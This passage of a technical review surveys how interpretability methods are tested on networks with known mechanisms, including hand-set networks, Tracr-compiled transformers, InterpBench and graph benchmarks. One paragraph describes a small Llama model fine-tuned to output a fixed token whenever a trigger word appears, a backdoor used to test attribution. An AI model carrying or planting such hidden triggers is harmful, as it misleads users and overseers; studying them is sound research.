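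This happens because the two networks agree only on strings of real letters. Both occlusion and integrated gradients use a blank as their reference, which doesn't change the counters but resets the automaton to its starting state. In the string acb, the c is irrelevant because a and b already form a subsequence. Occluding the c resets the automaton after the a, so it processes only the final b and outputs "no", and the c gets a score. Deleting the c would have left the output at "yes".

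Integrated gradients also depends on inputs between the blank and the real letter, where two versions of the same network can differ. Hao varied u in the counter network and got visibly different heatmaps for u = 8 and u = 64, although the amount added per letter differed by less than 0.001. But at 2 per cent of the way from the blank to the letter, that amount is tanh(0.16) = 0.16 for u = 8 and tanh(1.28) = 0.86 for u = 64.

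Occlusion did better on the automaton network than on the counter network, even though its heatmaps for the automaton network looked erratic. An erratic heatmap can still help find letters whose removal changes the answer.

All three gradient methods gave only zeros on the bracket network, which is heavily saturated. LRP found the matching bracket and often gave smaller scores to the other open brackets, which reflects how the network reads its stack.

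### Hand-set networks as a check on references, metrics and software

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to images, with a convolutional network of 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. The network detects a few chosen colours, counts the pixels of each, and outputs the most common one. Every pixel of those colours matters equally, so the correct heatmap is known. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed the test when the reference was the true background, a dark grey with an intensity of 20 out of 255, but both failed with the default black reference.

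They also used the network to test a popular heatmap metric, which inserts pixels in order of their scores and measures how the output changes. To imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs, they made the network respond unpredictably to colours it wasn't designed for. The metric's ranking of attribution methods then had a correlation of 0.02 with the ranking based on the known answer. Without the unpredictable responses, the correlation was 0.42, still low. This is direct evidence for the old concern that altered images make such metrics unreliable.

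*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) offers a collection of small hand-set networks that each test one kind of behaviour. In one of them, some inputs add the same amount to the logit of every class, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. DeepLIFT should give these inputs a score of zero, but the version in Captum, a widely used software library, gave them large scores. Captum applied a normalisation step to the probabilities, whereas the DeepLIFT paper recommends applying it to the logits. Moving the step to the logits reduced the error to zero. If the network had been trained instead of set by hand, researchers could easily have blamed it for the error.

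### From a short program to a transformer

Writing weights by hand becomes impractical for larger networks. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates the work by compiling a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute.

RASP has two main kinds of instruction. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do. Select and aggregate operations move information between positions, as attention heads do. "Select" marks which positions each position should read from, and "aggregate" averages the values there.

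This program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens up to that point are x:

is_x = (tokens == "x")

earlier = select(indices, indices, ≤)

fraction = aggregate(earlier, is_x)

For the input x a c x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line lets each position read from itself and everything before it. The third line averages the values each position reads, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

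Tracr first turns the program into a graph of operations and computes the values each variable can take. It then translates every operation into a block of neurons or an attention head, assigns these to layers so that each operation comes after the ones it depends on, and writes out the weight matrices. The layers communicate through the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each variable gets dimensions in this vector that no other variable uses.

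The compiled network for this program has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve describe the input, one holds is_x and one holds the fraction. The network has four blocks:

1. The first attention block does nothing. The architecture requires one before any neuron block.
2. The first neuron block looks up each token and writes 1 into the is_x dimension if it is an x.
3. The second attention block gives equal weight to all positions up to the current one, averages is_x over them, and writes the result into the fraction dimension.
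4. The last neuron block does nothing.

Tracr makes the attention weights nearly exact by multiplying the match scores by 100 before the softmax converts them into weights. Positions outside the selection then get practically no weight. Every sequence starts with a special token that a head can attend to when it selects nothing else.

The experimenter therefore knows what every dimension means, which block writes it and which blocks are idle. Switching off either active block sets the output to 0, and switching off either idle block changes nothing, so a method that scores components should credit only the two active blocks.

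Even though the program is completely known, the scores for input tokens are still open to dispute, as they were for aab. At the last position of x a c x, the output is 1/2. Replacing the a with another c doesn't change the output, so its score is 0. Deleting the a raises the output to 2/3, so its score is −1/6. Both scores are correct, each under a different definition of removing a token.

### What researchers have tested on compiled transformers

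Most uses of Tracr concern internal components. Lindner and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Conmy and colleagues that used compiled networks to check an automatic search for circuits.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compiles two programs for the rule "the previous token is a and the current one is b". One applies the rule directly and the other splits it into steps. Their outputs match at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four tokens from a two-letter alphabet.

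For four intermediate variables, each stored in two directions of the residual stream, Lžičař switched off those directions and recorded how the logits changed, then tested which pairs of directions could reproduce this change on sequences held out from the fitting. The correct pair reproduced it almost perfectly, while pairs belonging to other variables left an error of at least 0.67, where 0 is a perfect match.

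But the best of 500 random pairs came within 0.009 to 0.058 of the correct pair, and at the final output all 500 did as well as the correct pair. The test also relied on the compiler to define the change that the pairs had to explain. The test shows that one can confirm a proposed mechanism inside a compiled network, which is easier than discovering one.

Attribution to input tokens has received much less attention. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues named gradient-based attribution as a candidate for testing on compiled transformers, but comparisons of attribution methods on these models are still hard to find. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compares several token-attribution methods on an ordinary language model and acknowledges that its comparison has no ground truth.

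Lee and colleagues' collection includes a language model, but it is trained. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to reply with one fixed token whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. On the version that responds most reliably, removing one token at a time assigned all of the score to the trigger, while integrated gradients assigned it only 4 per cent. This agrees with the poor record of integrated gradients on other generative models, but the experimenters know only the trigger, not how the model detects it.

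### A library of 121 programs

A benchmark needs more than a few example programs, and RASP is awkward to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, used language models to help produce 121 programs and the transformers compiled from them. They collected ideas for simple sequence tasks, such as replacing each element with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd, and asked GPT-4 to write the programs.

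Each program had to compile, match an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator, and produce a transformer that gave the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs. GPT-4 got 49 of the 121 programs right, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest. Most programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43. The largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

In a separate trial on 101 of the tasks, a newer GPT-4 version with 20 worked examples and five attempts per task solved 57, mostly easy ones. That limit is probably out of date, since *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that current language models can write the weights of small game-playing networks without a compiler. The mechanism of such a network is much less certain than that of a compiled one, because the main evidence for it is the model's design notes, and some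 models' reasoning is hidden.

### Are compiled weights too unlike learned ones?

Thurnherr and Scheurer acknowledge that compiled weights are much sparser and simpler than trained ones, which is the main objection to their benchmark. One of the game-playing networks is an extreme case of this sparsity and simplicity. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero, and it uses 6 of the 32 units in its first layer.

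In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compile algorithms into graph networks and also contrast sparse compiled solutions with learned ones, which are often dense. Trained networks also seem to use superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions in overlapping directions. Tracr rules this out by using separate dimensions.

These differences make some methods look better than they are. A method that examines one dimension at a time will find one variable in each, whereas a trained network might mix dozens in a single dimension. For methods that need a threshold to decide which components belong to the circuit, the threshold is also easy to choose, because the idle components have no effect. In a trained transformer, many components have small effects, so the choice of threshold matters.

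Compiled networks may make gradient methods look worse than they are. For example, Tracr's sorting program computes a target position for every token, and a later head uses these positions to fetch the right token. The head attends to one position with a weight so close to 1 that the gradient through that weight is practically zero. Attribution patching would therefore give a score near zero to the block that computes the target positions, although the whole sort depends on it.

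If a head selects several positions equally, the gradient is very large instead. With four positions selected, raising the match score of one by 0.01 lifts its weight from 0.25 to 0.475, because match scores are multiplied by 100.

Thurnherr and Scheurer reply that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret these simpler ones, so compiled networks are suitable for testing methods, if not for developing them. Zhang and colleagues make the argument precise. A single failure is enough to refute the claim that a method works on every network of some class, but success on one network does not prove it. Lindner and colleagues likewise treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

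The reply is convincing for faults such as LRP's blank stretches or the error in Captum, but weaker where the hard switching itself causes the failure. Lee and colleagues ran the same methods on hand-set networks and on networks trained for the same task. Most methods did worse on the trained networks, partly because these networks had learned the task imperfectly.

But in a test where one input cancels the effect of another, the gradient methods did better on the trained networks. Integrated gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175 on the hand-set network and 0.060 on the trained one, and DeepLIFT's results were almost the same. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over several neurons, so that the gradient rarely vanishes completely.

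A gradient method that fails on a compiled transformer may therefore still work on a trained one. But the failure shows that the method can miss this kind of mechanism, and it would be worth checking whether trained networks contain similar switches before dismissing the failure.

### Newer compilers and compressed networks

Later compilers mainly widen the range of programs one can write. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) added loops, by reusing the same layer several times, and replaced Tracr's lookup tables with lists of rules. The rules make more complex programs practical, because ALTA needs only one hidden unit per rule, whereas a full table for ten variables with ten values each would need ten billion. The attention is still all-or-nothing, and the networks still lack layer normalisation, the rescaling step that nearly all language models use.

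Shaw and colleagues also prove that if a part of a program makes no difference on a set of inputs, some weights can change freely without affecting the outputs on those inputs. An attribution test therefore needs inputs that exercise every part of the program. Otherwise, a method could correctly assign zero to a component that is essential to the program.

Other work puts compiled algorithms into ordinary language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained model to reproduce the internal representations of a Tracr network. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) writes circuits into pretrained weights without training, and notes that current architectures violate several of Tracr's assumptions, including those about positions and normalisation. Both methods place the circuit in a realistic network, but the pretrained model may already have its own way of doing part of the task, in which case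 the experimenter knows only the added mechanism.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled networks more natural by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained a single matrix to map between the original dimensions and the smaller set. The training rewarded both correct outputs and a close match to the original network after every layer.

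The network that computes the fraction of tokens that are x needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions to work as well as before. After compression to 8 dimensions, is_x and the fraction mostly kept dimensions of their own, the irrelevant letters disappeared, and the position labels shared overlapping directions, an example of superposition among known features.

The sorting network matched its original less closely after compression. It still sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The compressed network seems to store each target position as a single number, whereas the original marks each one with a 1 in a separate dimension.

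An attribution method could therefore describe the compressed network correctly and still disagree with the program, even though training had changed only one matrix and explicitly rewarded staying close to the original. To produce more natural weights without losing the known answer, training must test the mechanism itself. Semi-synthetic transformers are built this way.

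## Training a transformer to contain a chosen circuit

Semi-synthetic transformers learn their weights by gradient descent, with a loss that depends on their mechanism as well as their answers. Interchange interventions test the mechanism. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, then reruns it on the base with one component's activation replaced by its value from the source. If that component stores a known variable of a known program, making the same replacement in the program gives the output the network should produce.

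### Interchange intervention training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, built a training method on this idea. They assign each variable V of the program to a set of network components, Π(V), and train the network to match the program after every swap:

IIT loss = Σ over pairs (b, s) of Loss( program(b, V from s), network(b, Π(V) from s) )

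Here b is the base, s is the source, and "V from s" means that V takes the value it has on the source.

One of their examples shows why correct outputs are not enough. The program computes "x₁ and x₂" and has one variable for each input. The network has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It's right on all four inputs, since only (1, 1) gives a sum above 1. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swap the first variable. In the program, both variables are now 1, so the answer is "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the answer is "false".

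Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the program and the network agree. Two variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs give 32 swaps. The network gets six wrong, so its accuracy is 81.25 per cent. A single training update raised this to 100 per cent without changing any of the four ordinary answers.

Geiger and colleagues also prove that if the loss is zero, swaps in the program and in the network always have the same effect. But the proof covers only components assigned to a variable, and a transformer usually has other components.

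### What the strict version adds

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the nodes compute

A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = x

and the output is A + B − C. Node A is the one assigned to the program. The output is always correct, because B and C cancel. Swapping A also works. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, the output is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, just as in the program. The IIT loss is therefore zero. But swapping B gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although the program has nothing that corresponds to B and the output should have stayed at 5. An attribution method that gave B a high score would be right about the network, and the benchmark would mark it wrong.

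Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss for swaps outside the circuit:

strictness loss = Σ over pairs (b, s) of Loss( correct output for b, network(b, U from s) )

where U is a component that no variable of the program uses. In the example, swapping B gives 8 instead of 5, a squared error of 9, and gradient descent can remove it by setting the output's weights on B and C to zero. A third term, the behaviour loss, is the ordinary error on inputs without any swap.

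Gupta and colleagues trained the same models with and without the strictness loss. Many components outside the circuit had a large effect on the output when the loss was left out. With the loss included, no component outside the circuit in the 16 main models changed the output in more than 9 per cent of swaps, and for most of these components the share rounded to zero.

### The 86 models

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers, 85 of which have circuits taken from compiled Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The tasks include removing repeated tokens, labelling tokens as rare or frequent, and computing the fraction of x's so far. The compiled networks often have one or two attention heads per layer. The trained transformers have up to four, so that some heads can remain outside the circuit. Each head of the compiled network corresponds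 to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the trained one.

The remaining model has a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. After "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to", the next word should be "Anna". One head in the circuit detects the repeated name, another passes it on, and a third raises the logits of every name except the repeated one.

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they scored 100 per cent on interchange intervention accuracy and on its strict counterpart, the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. They added 69 models after their evaluation, and most of these score slightly below 100 per cent, the lowest at 99.6 per cent.

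The collection is less varied than its size suggests. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) found that 48 of the models have the same circuit as one of eight others, and that one released model is defective. The duplication is unsurprising because dozens of the programs apply a single function, such as the cosine or the cube root, to every element of a list. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso looked through the tasks released by then. They judged that some did not work as intended and that others were pure memorisation, and considered five the most robust.

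Making more of these models also takes effort, because the training procedure often fails. Tan and colleagues tried it on 30 further TracrBench programs. In 21 cases, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile. They kept the other eight.

### Scoring the edges of a circuit

A circuit discovery method returns a set of edges, which are connections from the output of one component to the input of another. Since the true edges are known, one can count how many true and false edges the method keeps. Every method has a setting that controls how many edges it keeps. Varying this setting traces out a ROC curve, and the area under the curve is the edge-level AUROC.

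Suppose a network has 110 possible edges, 10 of which belong to the circuit. At a strict setting, a method keeps 8 true edges and 4 false ones, so its true positive rate is 0.8 and its false positive rate is 0.04. At a looser setting, it keeps all 10 true edges and 20 false ones, so the rates are 1 and 0.2. If straight lines join these points to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), the area under the lines is 0.96.

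Two thirds of the edges kept at the looser setting are false, even though this area looks excellent. The area also depends on which settings the experimenter tried. Without the strict setting, it would be 0.90 for the same method on the same network.

The discovery methods treat an attention head's query, key and value inputs separately, but the training determines only which whole heads belong to the circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore count a head as found if a method selects any of its parts.

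### The methods and their ranking

They compared five methods:

- ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works backward from the output, intervening on one edge at a time and removing it if the output changes too little.
- Node-level subnetwork probing learns a mask over the components by gradient descent, with a penalty for each one it keeps.
- Edge-level subnetwork probing does the same with a mask over the edges.
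- Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to edges, so it estimates all their effects at once from gradients.
- EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradient over ten points instead of using a single one.

For node-level probing, which returns no edges, an edge counts as found if the method keeps the components at both ends. This is how ACDC compared with the other four on the 16 main models:

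| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference, and values above 0.71 are conventionally considered large. ACDC was clearly better than node-level probing. In earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, the two performed about equally well. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from EAP with integrated gradients, and plain EAP did poorly. On one model, however, ACDC did worse than every method except plain EAP.

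The advantage over edge-level probing is statistically significant but tiny. Gupta and colleagues report using the Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. With 16 scores per method, an effect size of 0.742 would give a p-value of about 0.02 in that test, not the published 0.0004. The published values fit a paired test, which compares two methods model by model and can detect small differences if they are consistent. A paired test is also the better choice here, because all the methods ran on the same models.

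Tan and colleagues reran all five methods in 2026 on a partly different set of 16 models. In the table, the AUROC uses every available threshold. For precision and recall, each method could keep no more edges than the true circuit has. All figures are medians.

| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
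| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

Even the methods with an AUROC above 0.95 recovered fewer than 60 per cent of the true edges when they had to return a circuit of the right size. The median circuit contains only 5.7 per cent of the edges, so AUROC can stay high despite many errors, as it can with short motifs. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also ran both versions of EAP on 16 InterpBench models and found that about three quarters of their errors were missed edges rather than spurious ones.

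Which method ranks first depends on which points are used to draw the curve. Tan and colleagues' main evaluation uses ten fixed circuit sizes instead of every threshold. In that evaluation, EAP with integrated gradients has the highest median, ahead of ACDC. ACDC led in the original comparison, but not significantly, so neither method is clearly the best.

### Very small gradients

Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because the models had been trained until both intervention accuracies reached 100 per cent. They suggest that this could explain why subnetwork probing and plain EAP did worse than ACDC, which does not use gradients. If so, the low scores would partly result from how the benchmark was made.

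The loss used for scoring could produce this effect. On classification tasks, EAP used the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the correct answer's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of that answer. The gradient shrinks from −0.01 at p = 0.99 to −0.001 at p = 0.999.

Small gradients lower AUROC only when some shrink more than others, because dividing every edge's score by a thousand leaves the ranking unchanged. In an average over many inputs, an input with p = 0.99 counts ten times as much as one with p = 0.999, so a few uncertain inputs can determine the ranking. Saturation inside the network can lower AUROC further. Integrated gradients handles saturated regions better, and the version of EAP that uses it did much better.

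But other results fit this explanation less well. Edge-level subnetwork probing also relies on gradients, and it came very close to ACDC. In the 2026 rerun, plain EAP reached a median AUROC of 0.960, well above both kinds of probing. Tan and colleagues used separate validation data to choose between signed and absolute scores for each method, which may have helped, and they tested a different selection of models. It would be worth running EAP on the logit instead of the loss, and on earlier checkpoints of the same models. If its scores rose in either case, the original result would be weak evidence of how EAP performs on ordinary networks.

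ACDC may also have had an advantage because it tests edges by intervening on activations, which is how the training defined the circuit.

### Effects from outside the circuit

The strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to contribute to the output as long as its contribution is constant. In a modified version of the earlier example, A = 3x, B = 2 for every input, and the output is A + B. Swapping A gives the right result, and swapping B has no effect because its value is always 2. All the losses are zero and B is designated as outside the circuit, but setting B to zero changes the output from 3x + 2 to 3x.

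Gupta and colleagues looked for such contributions with two other interventions. Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over the data, and zero ablation replaces it with zero. Mean ablation of single components outside the circuit had little or no effect, which agrees with the swaps. Zero ablation outside the circuit had no effect in half of the 16 models, but large effects in a few. One model computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones. Zeroing the median component outside its circuit changed the output 75 per cent of the time, and zeroing the most influential one changed it every time.

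They concede that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable, since zero may be a value the component never takes. In the example with the constant, both answers are defensible, because B contributes to the output but not to how it differs between inputs. The right score depends on what the activation is compared with, just as an integrated gradients score depends on the reference input. The benchmark's answer key is based on comparison with other inputs from the same task.

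The results of mean-ablating everything outside the circuit at once are harder to dismiss. Seven of the 14 classification models fell below 90 per cent accuracy, and one that only has to copy its input fell to 63 per cent. The model that computes the fraction of x's had no outputs within 0.05 of the correct value. It had 84 per cent within 0.25, but that is a generous margin for a number between 0 and 1.

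Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activations at once can put a network in a state it has never been in. But if the components outside the circuit were constant, replacing them with their averages would change nothing. So unless the averages mixed different positions in the sequence, these components must vary with the input, and their joint variation matters even though swapping any one of them does almost nothing.

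The strictness loss used to train the main models swapped only one component at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected that two components outside the circuit could then act as backups for each other. They proposed swapping each component outside the circuit with a probability of one half, so that training sometimes swaps all of them at once. InterpBench's 69 later models were trained this way, but the original ranking of methods comes from the 16 earlier ones.

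### How realistic the models are

To assess realism, Gupta and colleagues compared compiled and semi-synthetic transformers with "natural" ones, which are small networks trained on the same tasks with ordinary supervised learning. For the task involving the fraction of x's, they measured how far the weight distributions of the compiled and semi-synthetic networks were from that of the natural network. The divergence was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the semi-synthetic one, where 0 means identical distributions.

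This shows little more than that the weights are no longer mostly zeros. Shuffling all the weights in a matrix would destroy the mechanism without changing their distribution.

A more relevant test ran ACDC on compiled, semi-synthetic and natural networks, removed the components it rejected at various thresholds, and recorded the accuracy. The semi-synthetic networks' accuracy correlated with the natural networks' at 0.80, compared with 0.57 for the compiled networks. ACDC also tended to score higher on compiled networks than on semi-synthetic ones, so the training seems to remove some of what makes compiled circuits artificially easy for ACDC. Networks trained without the strictness loss had a slightly higher correlation, 0.86, but this comparison covered only five tasks, and Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a conclusion.

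These results make the models comparable to other tiny networks trained on one task, but such networks are still very different from language models. Tan and colleagues note that the models have no normalisation layers. The models' circuits are also unusually clean. In most of the 16 main models, swapping a component in the circuit changes the output nearly every time. Gupta and colleagues measured the same thing in GPT-2 small, using its published indirect-object circuit and leaving out one early block of neurons whose status is unclear. On average, swapping a component inside the circuit changed the output 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for a component outside it, and some components outside had larger effects than some inside.

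### Whether it is a worst-case test

Gupta and colleagues nevertheless describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, and argue that a method that fails to find the circuit here will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. The term is confusing because the models are easy in most respects, and *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, also calls the tasks relatively simple. Gupta and colleagues are describing a minimum requirement, much as Lindner and colleagues treated success on compiled models.

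The argument holds only if these models are no harder for a method than a language model would be. It has some force for node-level subnetwork probing, which scored low in both evaluations. It is weak for plain EAP, because if the small gradients come from training each model to perfection on a single task, a language model, whose next-word predictions are often uncertain, may not have them to the same degree. Similarly, in one case from Lee and colleagues' tests on hand-set networks, gradient methods did better on the trained networks than on the artificial ones. A failure on InterpBench is a good reason to look for its cause, but it doesn't rule a method out.

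Rohan Gupta, the first author, later called the project elegant but "completely useless" on a personal website, because the approach does not scale. The number of combinations to swap grows exponentially with the number of components, unless one samples them. This is a serious obstacle to building large models with known circuits, but small ones can still help catch faults in a method, and several groups used them in 2026.

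### Models with several circuits

Each InterpBench model performs one task, whereas in language models the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things (polysemanticity). Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to reproduce this by training several known circuits into one transformer. They used four tasks, including checking whether brackets are balanced and removing repeated letters. A token at the start of each input identifies the task, and the circuits run through the same block of neurons.

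Combining tasks complicates the swaps. If the base is a string of letters and the source belongs to the bracket task, swapping the task token makes the bracket program run on letters, which it has no rule for, so they replaced such letters with random brackets. They released the trained models but did not test whether the neurons had become polysemantic.

They had meant to use the models to test sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. But they noticed that a failure would be hard to interpret, because if an autoencoder did not find the expected features, the autoencoder could be at fault, or the training might not have produced the intended mechanism.

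Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended the benchmark in other ways, and successors with several known circuits in one transformer are hard to find. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of 163 components in 84 of the circuits. It gives an AI agent the correct circuit and tests whether the agent can explain what each component does. Tan and colleagues use the models to train a network to recognise circuit edges. On unseen models, the network's median AUROC was 0.946, but it recovered only 46 per cent of the true edges when limited to the number of edges in the true circuit.

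*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids the ambiguity about autoencoders by testing them on artificial activations instead of a trained transformer's. It generates these activations from a large set of known features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies, so any feature an autoencoder misses is the autoencoder's failure. One type of autoencoder, based on a procedure called matching pursuit, reconstructed the activations better by exploiting the noise from overlapping features, without learning the planted features.

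## What the known answer guarantees in each design

When an attribution method misses a planted answer, the cause may be the method or the network. How well an experimenter can identify the cause depends on whether the answer was fixed in the data, the weights or the training loss.

| Design | Known about the data | Known about the network | Learned weights? | What the method scores | Known side effect of planting |
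|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded motifs | Position of every inserted motif, and the label rule if the experimenter wrote it | Its accuracy and its responses to tests | Yes | Bases in the input | Insertions shift the base composition, and chance matches add unplanted motifs |
| Inserted shortcuts | The inserted tokens and the label they determine | Its accuracy with and without the shortcut | Yes | Tokens in the input | The rule is much easier to learn than ordinary text |
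| Hand-built or compiled networks | The correct output for every valid input | Every weight and its purpose | No | Input positions or internal components | Sparse weights and all-or-nothing switches, which can make gradients vanish or explode |
| Semi-synthetic transformers | The program that determines the correct outputs | Which components carry the program's variables, as far as swaps can show | Yes, under a loss that forces the circuit | Connections between components | Possibly very small gradients, and some effects from outside the circuit |

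Only hand-built, compiled and semi-synthetic networks have a known mechanism. In semi-synthetic networks, that mechanism is guaranteed only for the kind of intervention used in training.

### When the network uses something else

Work on graphs provides some of the clearest examples of networks that ignore the planted answer. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds, and a graph network computes its output by passing information along the edges. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, writes that this field used planted answers from the start. The 2019 paper on GNNExplainer, the first attribution method designed specifically for graph networks, tested it on random graphs whose labels depended on small planted patterns.

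Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, warned that such comparisons can mislead because the trained network may not use the planted pattern. They describe five pitfalls:

- **Bias term:** the network recognises one class and assigns everything else to the other by default, so no part of an input from the default class deserves credit.
- **Redundant evidence:** the input contains more evidence than the network needs, and the network uses only some of it.
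- **Trivial explanation:** a crude rule that never looks at the network, such as highlighting the nearest nodes, already finds the pattern.
- **Weak network:** the network has not learned the task well.
- **Misaligned architecture:** the network's design leads it to solve the task in another way.

*DT+GNN* (2022), which describes a graph network built from decision trees with human-readable rules, gives an example of the bias-term problem. On a task with "houses" and cycles, the network learned to recognise houses and treated cycles as "not houses". The attributions were correct for houses but not for cycles, because the network had no rule for recognising a cycle. The same can happen in DNA if the negative class has its own motif and the network only detects whether the positive motif is missing.

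*GNNInterpreter* (2022) notes that when evidence is redundant and the answer key lists only one of several valid explanations, a correct attribution looks weak. The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* includes three replacement benchmarks, one of which tests how methods handle negative evidence. Tortorella (2025) addresses the architecture problem by searching real molecular datasets for patterns that distinguish the classes and that graph networks can learn. The search produced 15 ready-made datasets, though a network can still fail to use a pattern that it could have learned.

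Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found strong signs of this. They trained three kinds of graph network on four synthetic datasets, and each network classified all the training, validation and test graphs correctly. In one dataset, every graph contains either a house (five nodes and six edges) or a ring (five nodes and five edges), and the label records which.

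The extra edge reveals the label. A node's degree is the number of edges attached to it, and the average degree is 2.08 in every graph with a house and 2 in every graph with a ring. A network can therefore classify all the graphs correctly by comparing the average degree with a threshold, without recognising houses. The same method works on two of the other three datasets.

Fontanesi and colleagues then wrote a second answer key, which marks the nodes with a degree above 3 because they raise the average. They scored integrated gradients and CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, against both keys. These are the AUROCs on the dataset with houses and rings:

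| Network | Integrated gradients, planted pattern | Integrated gradients, high-degree nodes | CAM, planted pattern | CAM, high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

GESN is a recursive network whose internal weights stay at their random starting values, while GIN and GC are convolutional. Someone with only the planted key would have judged both attribution methods mediocre on GESN, although the methods may have described the network perfectly. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN used the average degree and that GIN and GC used the planted patterns. But on this dataset, GC also fits the high-degree key better than the planted one.

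This argument is somewhat circular, because it uses attribution methods to find out what the networks do. On the other two datasets where the trick works, integrated gradients scored at least 0.95 against the high-degree key for all three networks, so its scores there don't distinguish them. Fontanesi and colleagues think this is because every node has the same uninformative input features, which makes the gradient favour nodes with many connections. The better evidence comes from CAM, and from the fourth dataset, where the average degree does not reveal the label. On that dataset, both methods scored at least 0.94 against the planted key for all three networks.

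### The blame problem

In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) uses the term "blame problem" for cases where an explanation scores badly and nobody can tell whether the explanation method or the network is responsible. The problem affects tests on synthetic data and tests that remove features, randomise the network or compare heatmaps with human judgement.

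One of the examples uses synthetic points in several clusters, with some features labelled irrelevant for each cluster in the answer key. The horizontal feature is labelled irrelevant for one cluster, but the trained network's nearest decision boundary uses it to separate that cluster from its neighbours. An attribution method that identified the feature as relevant would therefore describe the network correctly but receive a lower score.

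Akhavan Rahnama exempts only tests that take the answer from a model simple enough to read, such as logistic regression. Hand-set and compiled networks can also be read, so they qualify too. But a method that succeeds on such simple models may not succeed on black boxes, and the experimenter has to define the correct scores separately for each type of model.

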